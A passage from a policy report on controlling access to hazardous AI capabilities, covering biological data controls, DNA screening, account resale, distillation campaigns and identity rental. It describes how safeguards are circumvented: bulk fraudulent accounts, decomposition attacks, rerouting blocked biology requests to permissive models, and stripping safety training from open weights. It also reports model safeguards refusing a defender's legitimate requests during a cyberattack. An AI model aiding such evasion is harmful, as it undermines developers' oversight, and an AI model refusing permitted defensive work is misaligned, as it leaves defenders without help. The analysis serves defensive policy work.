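The proposal relies on early evidence that leaving data out of training weakens a model. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, excluded data on certain viruses, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Further training on some of the excluded data improved Evo 2's predictions. Excluding data is therefore not enough if others can obtain it and train the model on it later.

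The restrictions would apply only to newly created data and would become stricter at higher levels. Milder controls include access logs and caps on how much each user can download. For especially sensitive data, researchers would use a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data and only checked results can leave. If they trained a model there on highly hazardous data, they could not take its weights out. Health researchers in England already use this approach for patient records, though not for large-scale AI training.

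Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls could make it safer to release models openly, because users would lack the data needed to make the models dangerous. They would lift the controls for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when rapid sharing saves lives.

The main uncertainty is whether a model needs data closely related to a hazardous capability to acquire it. Some models already predict the fitness of viruses from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. If models can generalise this well, the levels will need revision. OpenAI's protein results are a reason to take that possibility seriously, since its models seem to draw on mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as biology, although designing a protein is much simpler than designing a virus.

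### Customer screening for synthetic DNA

A biological design cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check the customer before shipping it.

Under the best practices that Carter and Butchello describe, a company checks a customer's institutional affiliation even for a harmless sequence. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the company investigates further and often asks for documents about the institution and signed approval from its biosafety officer. These checks are stricter than anything NTI proposes for AI tools. Microsoft researchers have tested whether biological AI tools could weaken sequence screening, and they restrict access to the sensitive parts of that work.

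Screening in the United States has been largely voluntary. A 2024 federal framework set out to make screening a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing it. At the start of 2026, no federal law required every DNA company to screen its customers.

A DNA company's customer screening adds most when it checks different things from the AI developer's screening. Suppose the developer and the DNA company each wrongly approve 10% of dangerous applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both, but the figure could be as high as 10% if both rely on the same university affiliation. A biosafety officer's signature is valuable because it adds the judgment of someone who knows the laboratory.

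### How strong the evidence of hazard is

Much of the evidence comes from testing what AI models know. OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 as "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". The model scores 85% on the hazardous-knowledge test, above the 80% threshold for concern, when OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to allow for knowledge that safety training may hide. With this adjustment, the model exceeds the thresholds on three of four tests, according to Infobae. SecureBio also found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable in biology, but saw no clear jump from earlier models.

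Models have done less well on some design tasks. In June, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 succeeded on 3% of problems that involved telling working proteins from similar ones that fail, below OpenAI's 50% threshold for concern. The protein-design results from November came from different tests, so they do not show how much this ability has improved.

A high score on a written test also does not show that someone could do the laboratory work with a model's help. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in February 2026, that compared novices with and without access to AI models from mid-2025. They found no significant difference on the main outcome. This is evidence against a large benefit for beginners from the models of that time, and it is stronger evidence on this question than any written test.

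A smaller benefit could still have gone unnoticed. If 5% of unaided novices could complete a difficult task and a model doubled that to 10%, a trial with 100 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. These figures are invented, but low success rates are always hard to compare, and they matter if one attacker can cause a disaster.

The trial also does not show how much a trained biologist would gain, or what specialised tools add. It tested models from around July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. OpenAI may have applied that label before its models gave novices much practical help, but they have become more capable since. A new trial with current models would be more informative, though it would soon be out of date too. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-Rosalind in less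 than seven months, while the results from Hong and colleagues appeared more than half a year after the models they tested.

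## Resale of AI accounts and the limits on each customer

Most people who use Claude or ChatGPT open an ordinary account and never apply for special access. The developer limits where people can open these accounts, how much they can use them and sometimes how many they can verify. Resellers get around these limits by collecting accounts in bulk and charging other people to use them.

### Regional bans, usage limits and identity checks

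Developers have different rules about where they sell. Anthropic explained in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, for national security reasons. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but accepts some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Google accepts customers in Hong Kong and Singapore if they do not use its models for distillation (training one model on another's answers).

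Usage limits cap how much one account can do in a set period. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for paying subscribers, partly because some were sharing accounts or reselling access. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. The existing limits reset every five hours, so someone working a 40-hour week would use about eight five-hour allowances, whereas a group sharing one account around the clock could use 33. A weekly limit therefore restricts a shared account much more than an ordinary one, but it does not stop anyone from using several accounts.

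Identity checks can make extra accounts harder to get. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced ID checks for organisations that wanted its most advanced models. Each identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so someone who wanted 1,000 verified organisations at once would need 1,000 documents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more selective approach. The company can ask for proof of identity when it sees signs that a user is reselling Claude or working from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

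### How many accounts a distillation campaign needs

Developers often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Using it to copy a rival's model breaks the leading American developers' terms of service. Copying a model this way also takes a very large number of requests and answers, so a limit on each account should make it harder.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based these attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. Its announcement does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the count.

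These figures average about 670 exchanges per account. A cap of 1,000 per account would not have affected the average account, and the three companies could have made all 16 million exchanges with 16,000 accounts, fewer than they already had. With a cap of 100, they would have needed 160,000 accounts, but the cap would also have stopped many ordinary customers.

The number of exchanges per account varied a lot. Anthropic counted only hundreds of accounts for Moonshot, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. A cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would have forced Moonshot to find at least 3,400 accounts. That might not have been difficult, since Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

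The table shows more figures that Anthropic published later in the year. The first row comes from its June letter to two US senators, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, and the other rows come from its September report on misuse.

| Company and period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
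|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

At six exchanges a day, Moonshot's accounts would have looked like light users' accounts, and no cap that customers would tolerate would have stopped them. Alibaba's accounts stood out more on the busiest day, but a programmer using an automated coding tool can also make hundreds of requests in a day. The averages over longer periods probably understate how heavily the companies used each account, because some accounts would not have lasted the whole period.

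Anthropic later put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges, over nine times the February figure for all three companies. Distillation may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it.

### Disputes over the accusations

Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, according to Eastland in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. It also did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, was interviewed by Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. He rejected the June accusation as an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and said that distillation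 was common across the industry. In September Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and training on them.

Some critics called Anthropic hypocritical, because AI developers commonly train models on copyrighted work without permission. Music publishers are suing the company over its use of song lyrics, which it argues is fair use. These critics were questioning whether distillation is wrong, not whether it happened. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, and it has used the distillation campaigns to argue for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

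US security agencies have since made similar accusations. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint warning on 8 September, including Alibaba and the three from February. This supports Anthropic's account, but the agencies may have relied partly on data from the developers.

It is unclear how much the companies gained. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the American security think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the units of text that models process. CNAS argues that even a third of this would exceed by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is estimated to have used in one stage of training its R1 model. A third would actually be 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges, so if they were of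 average length, it got 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than the estimate for that stage. MiniMax, which made almost 80% of the exchanges, is more likely to have gained a lot.

### Who sells access, and at what price

Many ordinary customers buy on the resale market, as do companies that want to distil a model. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Feldman (2026) reports in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that such resellers advertise openly and take payment in yuan.

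*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), a blog post from a security vendor, divides the market into layers. Merchants supply accounts and payment cards, pool operators combine hundreds of accounts, and resellers sell pool access to the public. Many businesses do more than one of these jobs. The layers let people specialise, so a reseller need not know how to create accounts, and a pool operator can replace a banned account without the customer noticing.

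Resellers offer very large discounts. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of research by the think tank ChinaTalk, reports prices for Claude as low as 10% of the usual rate. Lenhard tracked 49 Chinese resellers, and the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94 to 98%. One package offered $3,333 of Claude usage for 425 yuan, or about $60. According to The Hacker News, Okta's researchers found a service in their August 2026 study that charged 5 to 15% of the official price.

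Resellers can afford these prices because many of them do not pay for what they sell. Some collect free trial credit or use stolen cards, while others split one subscription among several customers or resell discounted educational accounts. Some also make money by selling customers' requests and the model's answers as training data. A weekly usage limit reduces the profit from splitting subscriptions but does little to prevent the use of stolen cards or the sale of data.

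Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the market. One reseller of Claude had completed more than 50,000 transactions on Chinese shopping platforms by June, according to CNAS, though each may have been small. The service that Okta examined had only 881 users, 872 of them active, and researchers reported nearly 970 users for a similar service. Anonymous posters on a Chinese forum described a multi-billion-yuan distillation business but gave no evidence.

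Estimates for Russia are more detailed. UA.News' *Russian businesses are spending millions on underground access to ChatGPT and Claude* reports that the number of unofficial sellers grew from almost none at the end of 2025 to about 50 in August 2026. Their combined turnover was 100 to 150 million roubles a month, compared with about 700 million for companies that resell access more openly, usually through firms they own abroad. The turnover figures come from GPTunneL, one of the more open resellers, which competes with the unofficial ones.

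### Shell companies and foreign subsidiaries

Resellers can also look like ordinary business customers. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company it had set up, which had no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic took this as evidence that MiniMax wanted to collect customers' conversations for training. That is plausible, but MiniMax may also have left out its own models to hide the connection, or because Chinese customers could already buy them easily.

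A shell company can be genuinely registered, as the Oslo attacker's farm was. To detect one, the developer would have to find out who controls it and who its customers are. Anthropic asks about outside customers when it approves a firm for extra cyber access, but most business accounts do not need that approval.

Some companies get around a regional ban without hiding who they are. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal because US export controls on AI do not cover their subsidiaries. In June, OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation.

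The Atlantic Council compares this with the spyware trade, where companies set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid export controls. It recommends that sellers of AI access find out who ultimately owns their business customers and resellers. It also suggests tracking the people behind restricted companies, since they can start again under a new name.

Demand also comes from large, well-known organisations. Russia's National Payment Card System published requests to buy access to Claude and to OpenAI's coding tool, and the supermarket chain Magnit bought licences for Anthropic's coding tool. Companies like these probably want better software more than they want to hide, but they give business to sellers who also serve criminals.

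### Buyers who get a different model

A reseller's customers cannot easily tell which model is answering them. The German research centre CISPA tested a service that claimed to provide Google's Gemini 2.5. The service answered 37% of the questions in a medical test correctly, while Gemini 2.5 from Google itself scored about 84%.

Substitution can also work the other way. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, gave the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model. One of them, an IT worker handling data from a Russian defence agency, unknowingly sent Anthropic working login details for a government database.

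This kind of distillation is harder to detect than sending the same sort of question thousands of times, because the requests come from customers doing real work. These customers act as proxy buyers but cannot tip off Anthropic, because they do not know that their requests are going there.

### Cheap service and hazardous use

Many buyers of resold accounts want a lower price or a service that is unavailable where they live. Lenhard lists individual programmers, small start-ups and software companies among them. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Closing these accounts enforces the regional ban, but in most cases it prevents little direct harm.

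Other customers have done harm with ordinary access. A Chinese app studio used resellers to run a network of dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. It sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each conversation looked like harmless role-play, so a safeguard classifier that examined one conversation at a time would have been unlikely to block it. The fraud became clear only when investigators looked at the whole operation.

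A reseller's ordinary account has the same classifiers as any other ordinary account, and those classifiers blocked all 50 attempts in Anthropic's cyber test. To sell access to an approved tier, the reseller would need an approved customer's credentials or cooperation. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models. But it can only report attempts it detects, and the Discord group reportedly used Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

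In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily, along with every exchange connected with that request. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in regions where Anthropic does not sell it. The platform's developer then routed sensitive questions to another company's more permissive model instead.

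The classifiers could not settle every case. In another investigation, Anthropic found a reseller account that more than a dozen unrelated customers were using. One of them had drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers let it through because the research was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The customer's identity would have been the best evidence of intent, but the reseller had hidden it. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

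Distillation could eventually give someone hazardous capabilities even if every exchange is harmless. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology work or cyberattacks even when few of the exchanges were about those subjects. It also says the research found that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has not released the study's details, so it is hard to judge how many exchanges this takes.

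Zhipu tried to copy hazardous skills from Anthropic's Fable model by collecting cyber exchanges with it, but gave up because the model's safeguards interfered. It then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker.

### Linking accounts that belong together

Because each account can look normal on its own, developers try to find groups of accounts that belong to the same operation. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, which helped Anthropic connect them. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. In the buyers-and-detection formula, this makes the buyers' chances of being detected depend on each other, so one discovery can expose thousands of accounts.

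CNAS sorts the available evidence into what customers ask, who they claim to be, where they connect from and how they behave over time. A reseller can disguise identity and location and hide unusual behaviour among other customers' requests, but it cannot hide the requests themselves, because the model must process them to answer. That makes the content of requests especially useful, but developers do not always see it. Amazon, for example, promises customers who use Claude through its cloud service that it will not share their requests or the answers with the model's developer. Routing services, which let software companies reach many models through one account, can also hide who the final user is.

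Bans have often had only a brief effect. Alibaba allegedly started with a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. The operator of the biology platform returned within days of being banned. One large Chinese reseller lists the cost of bans alongside its ordinary operating expenses.

Bans can still raise the price of resold access. Suppose, using invented prices, that an account costs a reseller $10 and lasts for 670 exchanges before a ban. The account then adds about 1.5 cents to the cost of each exchange. If better checks raised the price of an account to $100, it would add 15 cents, and 24,000 accounts would cost $2.4 million instead of $240,000. A company that saves a great deal on training through distillation might pay the higher sum, but a reseller that competes on price could lose most of its customers. Tighter checks would then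 reduce casual resale more than distillation.

Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version, and newer models limit how customers can alter a conversation to reveal more. Zhipu's retreat from Fable suggests that protections in the model can work where account bans do not, but one company's experience is weak evidence. Hiding the full reasoning also disadvantages legitimate customers who want to see how the model reached an answer.

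### Identity checks and the Russian market

Tighter checks may lead more users to buy access through intermediaries. In October 2026, after Anthropic began stricter enforcement against Russian users, many users in Russia complained that they had lost access to Claude. The system asked them for a passport, but a Russian one did not restore the account. UA.News reports that users then turned to intermediaries more often, and GPTunneL predicted that the unofficial sellers' turnover could double by the end of the year.

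The checks did not create this market, which already had about 50 sellers in August, before the surge in demand that UA.News describes. A rise in resale also doesn't show that the checks failed. If 1,000 people lose their accounts, and 400 of them go to a reseller while 600 give up, the resale market gains 400 customers but total use falls by 60%. To judge the policy, Anthropic would need an estimate of how many Russians used Claude, through any route, before and after the checks, and no such estimate seems to be available.

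Customers who moved to resellers became harder to monitor. Before the checks, Anthropic could see each Russian user's account, but now it may see only the reseller's. These users' requests can pass through three or four intermediaries, each of which can read or sell them. Personhood credentials would stop resellers from inventing customers, but resellers could still pay real people to lend their identities.

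### Sharing information and taking resellers to court

A reseller can spread its traffic across several developers so that none of them sees the whole operation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, according to Eastland. The February investigation had already used evidence from other companies, which suggests that sharing helps identify who is responsible. It is not known whether sharing has reduced distillation.

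American law makes companies cautious about sharing more. Competition law restricts what rivals can tell each other, and the Stored Communications Act limits what they can disclose about customers. CNAS proposes official guidance that would let companies exchange technical signs of distillation without sharing the text of conversations. Companies could convert suspicious requests into digital fingerprints and compare them to find the same campaign on two platforms. Internet companies already use a similar method to remove terrorist content. Distillers could evade exact fingerprints by rewording each request, so the fingerprints would work best against campaigns that repeat the same requests.

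Existing law covers some of the resale trade. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may count as wire fraud or unauthorised computer access, and that handling the proceeds could be money laundering. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. Customers had used the service to make sexual images of people without their consent. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. A lawsuit can shut down a service and identify the people behind it, but it is slow, and operators abroad can start again under another name.

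Sanctions might reach further, though the legal position is unsettled. The US Commerce Department can put foreign resellers on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. CNAS noted on 2 June that the department did not count answering requests over the internet as an export under these rules, so a listing might not force developers to cut a reseller off. But on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the Atlantic Council describes as a use of export controls. The restrictions had ended by 1 July. Osmonbekov (2026) wrote on 28 June, in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

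Congress has considered closing this gap. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. In June two senators planned an amendment to the annual defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese companies found to be improperly training on American models' answers. CNAS wants the president to go further by barring American companies from serving named resellers and, if distillation continues, sanctioning the Chinese developers.

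Feldman argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue the resellers, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the plan announced in April would frighten Chinese AI companies. Sanctions are a bigger threat to a company like Alibaba, which has customers and investors abroad, than to a small reseller that takes payment in yuan and can change its name within a week.

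## What differs when the restricted good is an AI capability

AI access differs in several ways from the goods in the five consumer markets. For example, a reseller can let a dozen customers share one Claude account, while a cold tablet can be used only once. Some of these differences make proxy buying more dangerous, and others give the seller controls that no pharmacist has.

### When one answer is enough

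Someone who makes methamphetamine uses up each box of pseudoephedrine and needs more for the next batch, but someone who buys a model's answer can reuse it and send copies to other people. Recruits have to buy 5,000 boxes to supply 50 laboratories with 100 each, whereas one straw purchaser can get the same piece of hazardous advice for 50 people by asking once.

In the buyers-and-detection formula, this means *Q* = 1, so one buyer is enough under any cap short of refusing the request altogether. The table assumes a cap of 1,000 requests per account per month and a 0.5% chance that the developer catches any one account.

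| Requests needed in a month | Accounts needed | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 500 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 200,000 | 200 | 37% |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000 | Less than 0.01% |

Caps therefore work best against harms that grow with volume, such as distillation, scanning the internet for vulnerable computers, and romance fraud. An operator who can replace banned accounts may continue, as Alibaba allegedly did, but has to pay for the replacements.

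One objection is that a single answer is rarely enough to cause serious harm. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need help for weeks, including advice on failed experiments. Some answers also lose their value, since an exploit stops working on any computer whose owner has installed the fix. Both points make one leaked answer less alarming, but they barely strengthen the case for a per-customer cap. A project that takes 500 requests a month still fits within one account, and a cap low enough to stop it would also block the many honest researchers who ask as many questions.

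Splitting up a hazardous question does little to change this. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes "decomposition attacks", in which someone replaces a question that a model would refuse with a series of ordinary-looking ones. This raises *Q*, but probably only to a few dozen, far below any cap that customers would tolerate.

### Watching use and withdrawing access

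A shop can't see how its products are used after they are sold, but a developer that hosts a model can watch how customers use it, slow them down, update the safeguards and close accounts. This makes a long project riskier for a proxy than a single question. If monitoring has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flagging each hazardous request, and these chances are independent, the probability that none of *r* requests is flagged is 0.999^*r*, which is 99.9% for one request, 61% for 500 and 0.7% for 5,000.

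Monitoring can thus catch some of the projects that are too small for a cap to stop. The real figures would be worse, because a system that misses one request will probably miss similar ones too. Withdrawing access can stop an automated attack that depends on the model's continued help, but it cannot recall advice that someone has already copied.

Developers lose these controls when they publish a model's weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a large Llama model that Meta had released openly. Safety tests on the original model are therefore a poor guide to how altered copies will behave. If a customer tried something similar on a hosted model, the developer might detect it and close the customer's account.

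The main objection to monitoring is that it reduces customers' privacy. A company that uses a model to test its own defences gives the developer a description of its weaknesses, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into the developer's records. Some companies also have a legal duty to protect their customers' data and may prefer a developer that promises to monitor them less, so competition could weaken monitoring across the industry. Anthropic already lets some customers use its restricted models without data retention. An organiser can also make monitoring less effective by dividing a task among several accounts or providers, so that none of them handles all of it.

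Some forms of encryption let a computer analyse data without revealing its contents. They could reduce the conflict between security and privacy, but a developer would still need to show that these methods can detect misuse at a reasonable cost.

### Renting an identity

Linking each account to a verified person would exclude invented customers, but not real people who lend or sell their identities.

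*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system for registering AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf. One government agency knows who the owner is, and another knows which agents are linked to that owner's coded reference. Businesses that deal with an agent never learn the owner's name, but a legal authority can find it out by compelling both agencies to disclose what they know.

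He and colleagues, some of whom are from the organisations behind the system, acknowledge that a trace may lead to a "straw principal", a real person whom an organiser has recruited, paid or coerced into registering. The trace then correctly identifies who registered the agent but may not reach the person responsible. They expect a market in verified accounts to develop, as it has under other real-name systems.

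The system checks identity once per person, so a straw principal who passes can register any number of agents. The cap per person, *L*, is then effectively unlimited, so the organiser needs only one recruit. Hiding the owner's name from businesses also makes bans easier to evade, since a business that bans one agent cannot tell when the same owner returns with another. The registry can cut off all of an owner's agents, but only at the request of an authorised government agency. He and colleagues wrote before the system's launch, which was due in the third quarter of 2026, so they have no data on how often people abuse it.

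Personhood credentials could supply the missing cap. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes a version based on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents. A person shows the wallet to an issuer and receives *k* anonymous tokens for a set period. Opening a session on a website costs one token. If a site accepts several issuers, the number of sessions one person can open there is at most

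*N* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + …

where each *k* is the allowance from one issuer. If there is only one issuer and *k* = 1, each person gets one session per period.

Porcelli also considers a "renter" who sells their tokens. A website cannot distinguish a rented token from one the owner has given to their own software, so the design limits renting but does not detect it. In the formula, *L* becomes a real limit, while *d* stays close to zero. Someone who wanted 24,000 accounts at once would have to recruit 24,000 people, but one recruit would be enough to get a single answer.

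Today's wallets cannot enforce even that limit. They let a person hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer and delete old ones, so a renter can come back under a new pseudonym for more tokens. Porcelli cites a case of renting in Idena, an earlier system that verified people through tests that everyone took at the same time. Organisers rented the resulting digital keys from the people who had passed.

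*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) provides some evidence on what such help might cost. It examines 303 tasks on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people. Eight tasks involved creating accounts in bulk, mostly for $12 to $15 each. Another five offered $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to people who signed up to financial platforms and passed an identity check.

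At $12 to $15 each, 24,000 accounts would cost $288,000 to $360,000. The identity-checked sign-ups were cheaper, but they used referral links, so the person paying may have wanted only the referral bonus. Renting someone's identity for continued use would probably cost more.

These are also offers, not completed sales. The study's figures for completed work conflict, but its breakdown by channel suggests that workers had filled fewer than 1% of the available places. Some people do seem willing to take the work, since one account-creation task attracted 87 applications. About a third of all the tasks came through channels designed for software, but people can use those channels too, so this doesn't establish that an AI agent was acting alone.

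A recruit who accepts a task from software may have little to tell the police, but the marketplace could notice more. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after classifying the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new tasks, especially if the people posting them changed their wording.

### How long a limit lasts

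A would-be attacker has little reason to recruit a proxy if an equally capable model is free to download. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

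The lower figure comes from 70 separate cyber tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a Claude model from February. The gap was about seven months in simulated attacks on whole networks, though AISI considers that result weaker because it tested fewer scenarios. AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The simulations had no active defenders, so they don't show how well any of the models would do against a protected company.

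Estimates of general ability are similar. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the research group Epoch AI has a close estimate of four months.

The gap also varies with release dates. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises work by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who found that most major open models were two to six months behind when they were released. One of the best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. It was still the leading open model on 3 December, and by then the gap had grown to 93 days.

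A limit on a closed model is therefore best understood as a delay. If unrestricted access would add expected harm *h* per month, and an equally good substitute arrives after *G* months, the limit directly prevents at most *hG*. At the midpoints of AISI's ranges, *G* has fallen from 8 months to 5.5, which reduces that maximum by about 31%. Leaks through proxies reduce it further. But the delay can have lasting value, because flaws that defenders fix in those months stay fixed after the substitute arrives.

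The average gap may understate the protection against attackers with little money. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top on a widely used index, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. But an attacker may not need the hardware, because hosting companies sell access to large open models. They would then have to trust the host not to notice or report what they were doing.

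Other figures suggest the delay could shrink. Mozilla measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would close a 4.4-month gap in about 11 months. That is a long extrapolation from estimates by an advocate of open models, and a strong new closed model could quickly widen the gap again.

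Controls on ordinary accounts may also affect the delay. If open-weight developers catch up partly by distilling closed models, making distillation harder would increase *G*. The available estimates do not separate this effect from the developers' own progress.

### Honest users whom the limit excludes

Denying a cyber defender access to a model may also harm everyone who relies on that defender, whereas a patient who cannot buy pseudoephedrine may have to put up with a blocked nose. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, tried to use leading closed models during a cyberattack in 2026, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. The report doesn't include how much the refusals slowed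 the response.

The security company Hacktron worries more about restrictions that users cannot see. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write that a closed model sometimes becomes worse at security work without explanation, so that an older version does better. They tested eight models on finding 15 known flaws in a web application, and the open-weight models narrowly trailed the best closed ones. The test was small, and Hacktron sells AI security services. Hacktron ran the test because it wanted a fallback that no developer could restrict. Strict limits can push honest customers, as well as dishonest ones, towards open models.

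Vetted access is meant to solve this problem, but even a review with a two-day target, like that of Anthropic's lowest cyber tier, can be too slow during an attack. Defenders would need to apply before an emergency, and schools, hospitals and water utilities often lack the staff to do so or to use the model well. An approved security company may be more useful to them than their own account, though it would need permission to use the model for clients.

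### Three proposals and how they handle proxies

Wybitul would link access to categories of knowledge. Experts would sort sensitive topics by risk and choose a check for each. In one example, basic biology stays open, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and questions about the surface proteins of viruses require a biosafety certificate. The model would refuse a restricted request until the user passed the relevant check. A virologist could therefore gain access to restricted virology knowledge but not to hacking tools, which limits what any one proxy can pass on.

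Wybitul argues that verification is a clear improvement if the developer asks for it only where the model would otherwise refuse, because honest users can then get those answers and strict checks deter most attackers. The argument is weaker if verified users can act as proxies, because attackers could then obtain answers that the model previously gave nobody. Wybitul says attackers would need legitimate credentials, but does not discuss people who borrow or rent them. The suggested identity check costs under $2 per user and serves mainly to deter misuse and leave a record for investigators.

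Developers could also require verification for questions that models currently answer. This would make decomposition attacks harder but would inconvenience more honest users. Wybitul estimates from the topics of a million Claude conversations that a rule covering every query about pathogens would affect at most 0.85% of queries. The sample covers only free and Pro accounts, so it leaves out companies and laboratories that use Claude in other ways. The burden would also fall mostly on biologists, and the rule could affect a far higher share of their queries. A certificate that only some countries issue would exclude researchers elsewhere.

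Cyber-policy researchers proposed "differential access" in 2025. They began by asking which defenders would benefit most. They suggest favouring organisations that protect many others, such as software suppliers, and requiring stronger security from users of more capable models. Their proposed controls include staff background checks, regular renewal of approval, physical security keys and activity logs. For higher-risk models, people might have to work at secured terminals inside a controlled building.

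Most of these controls are better at stopping a thief than an approved employee who wants to help someone else. Logs and secured terminals could expose or discourage such an employee, but would not keep the employee from remembering an answer. The strictest version of differential access, in which customers receive only the findings, avoids the problem. An organiser would then have to corrupt the operator's staff or pass off someone else's system as their own.

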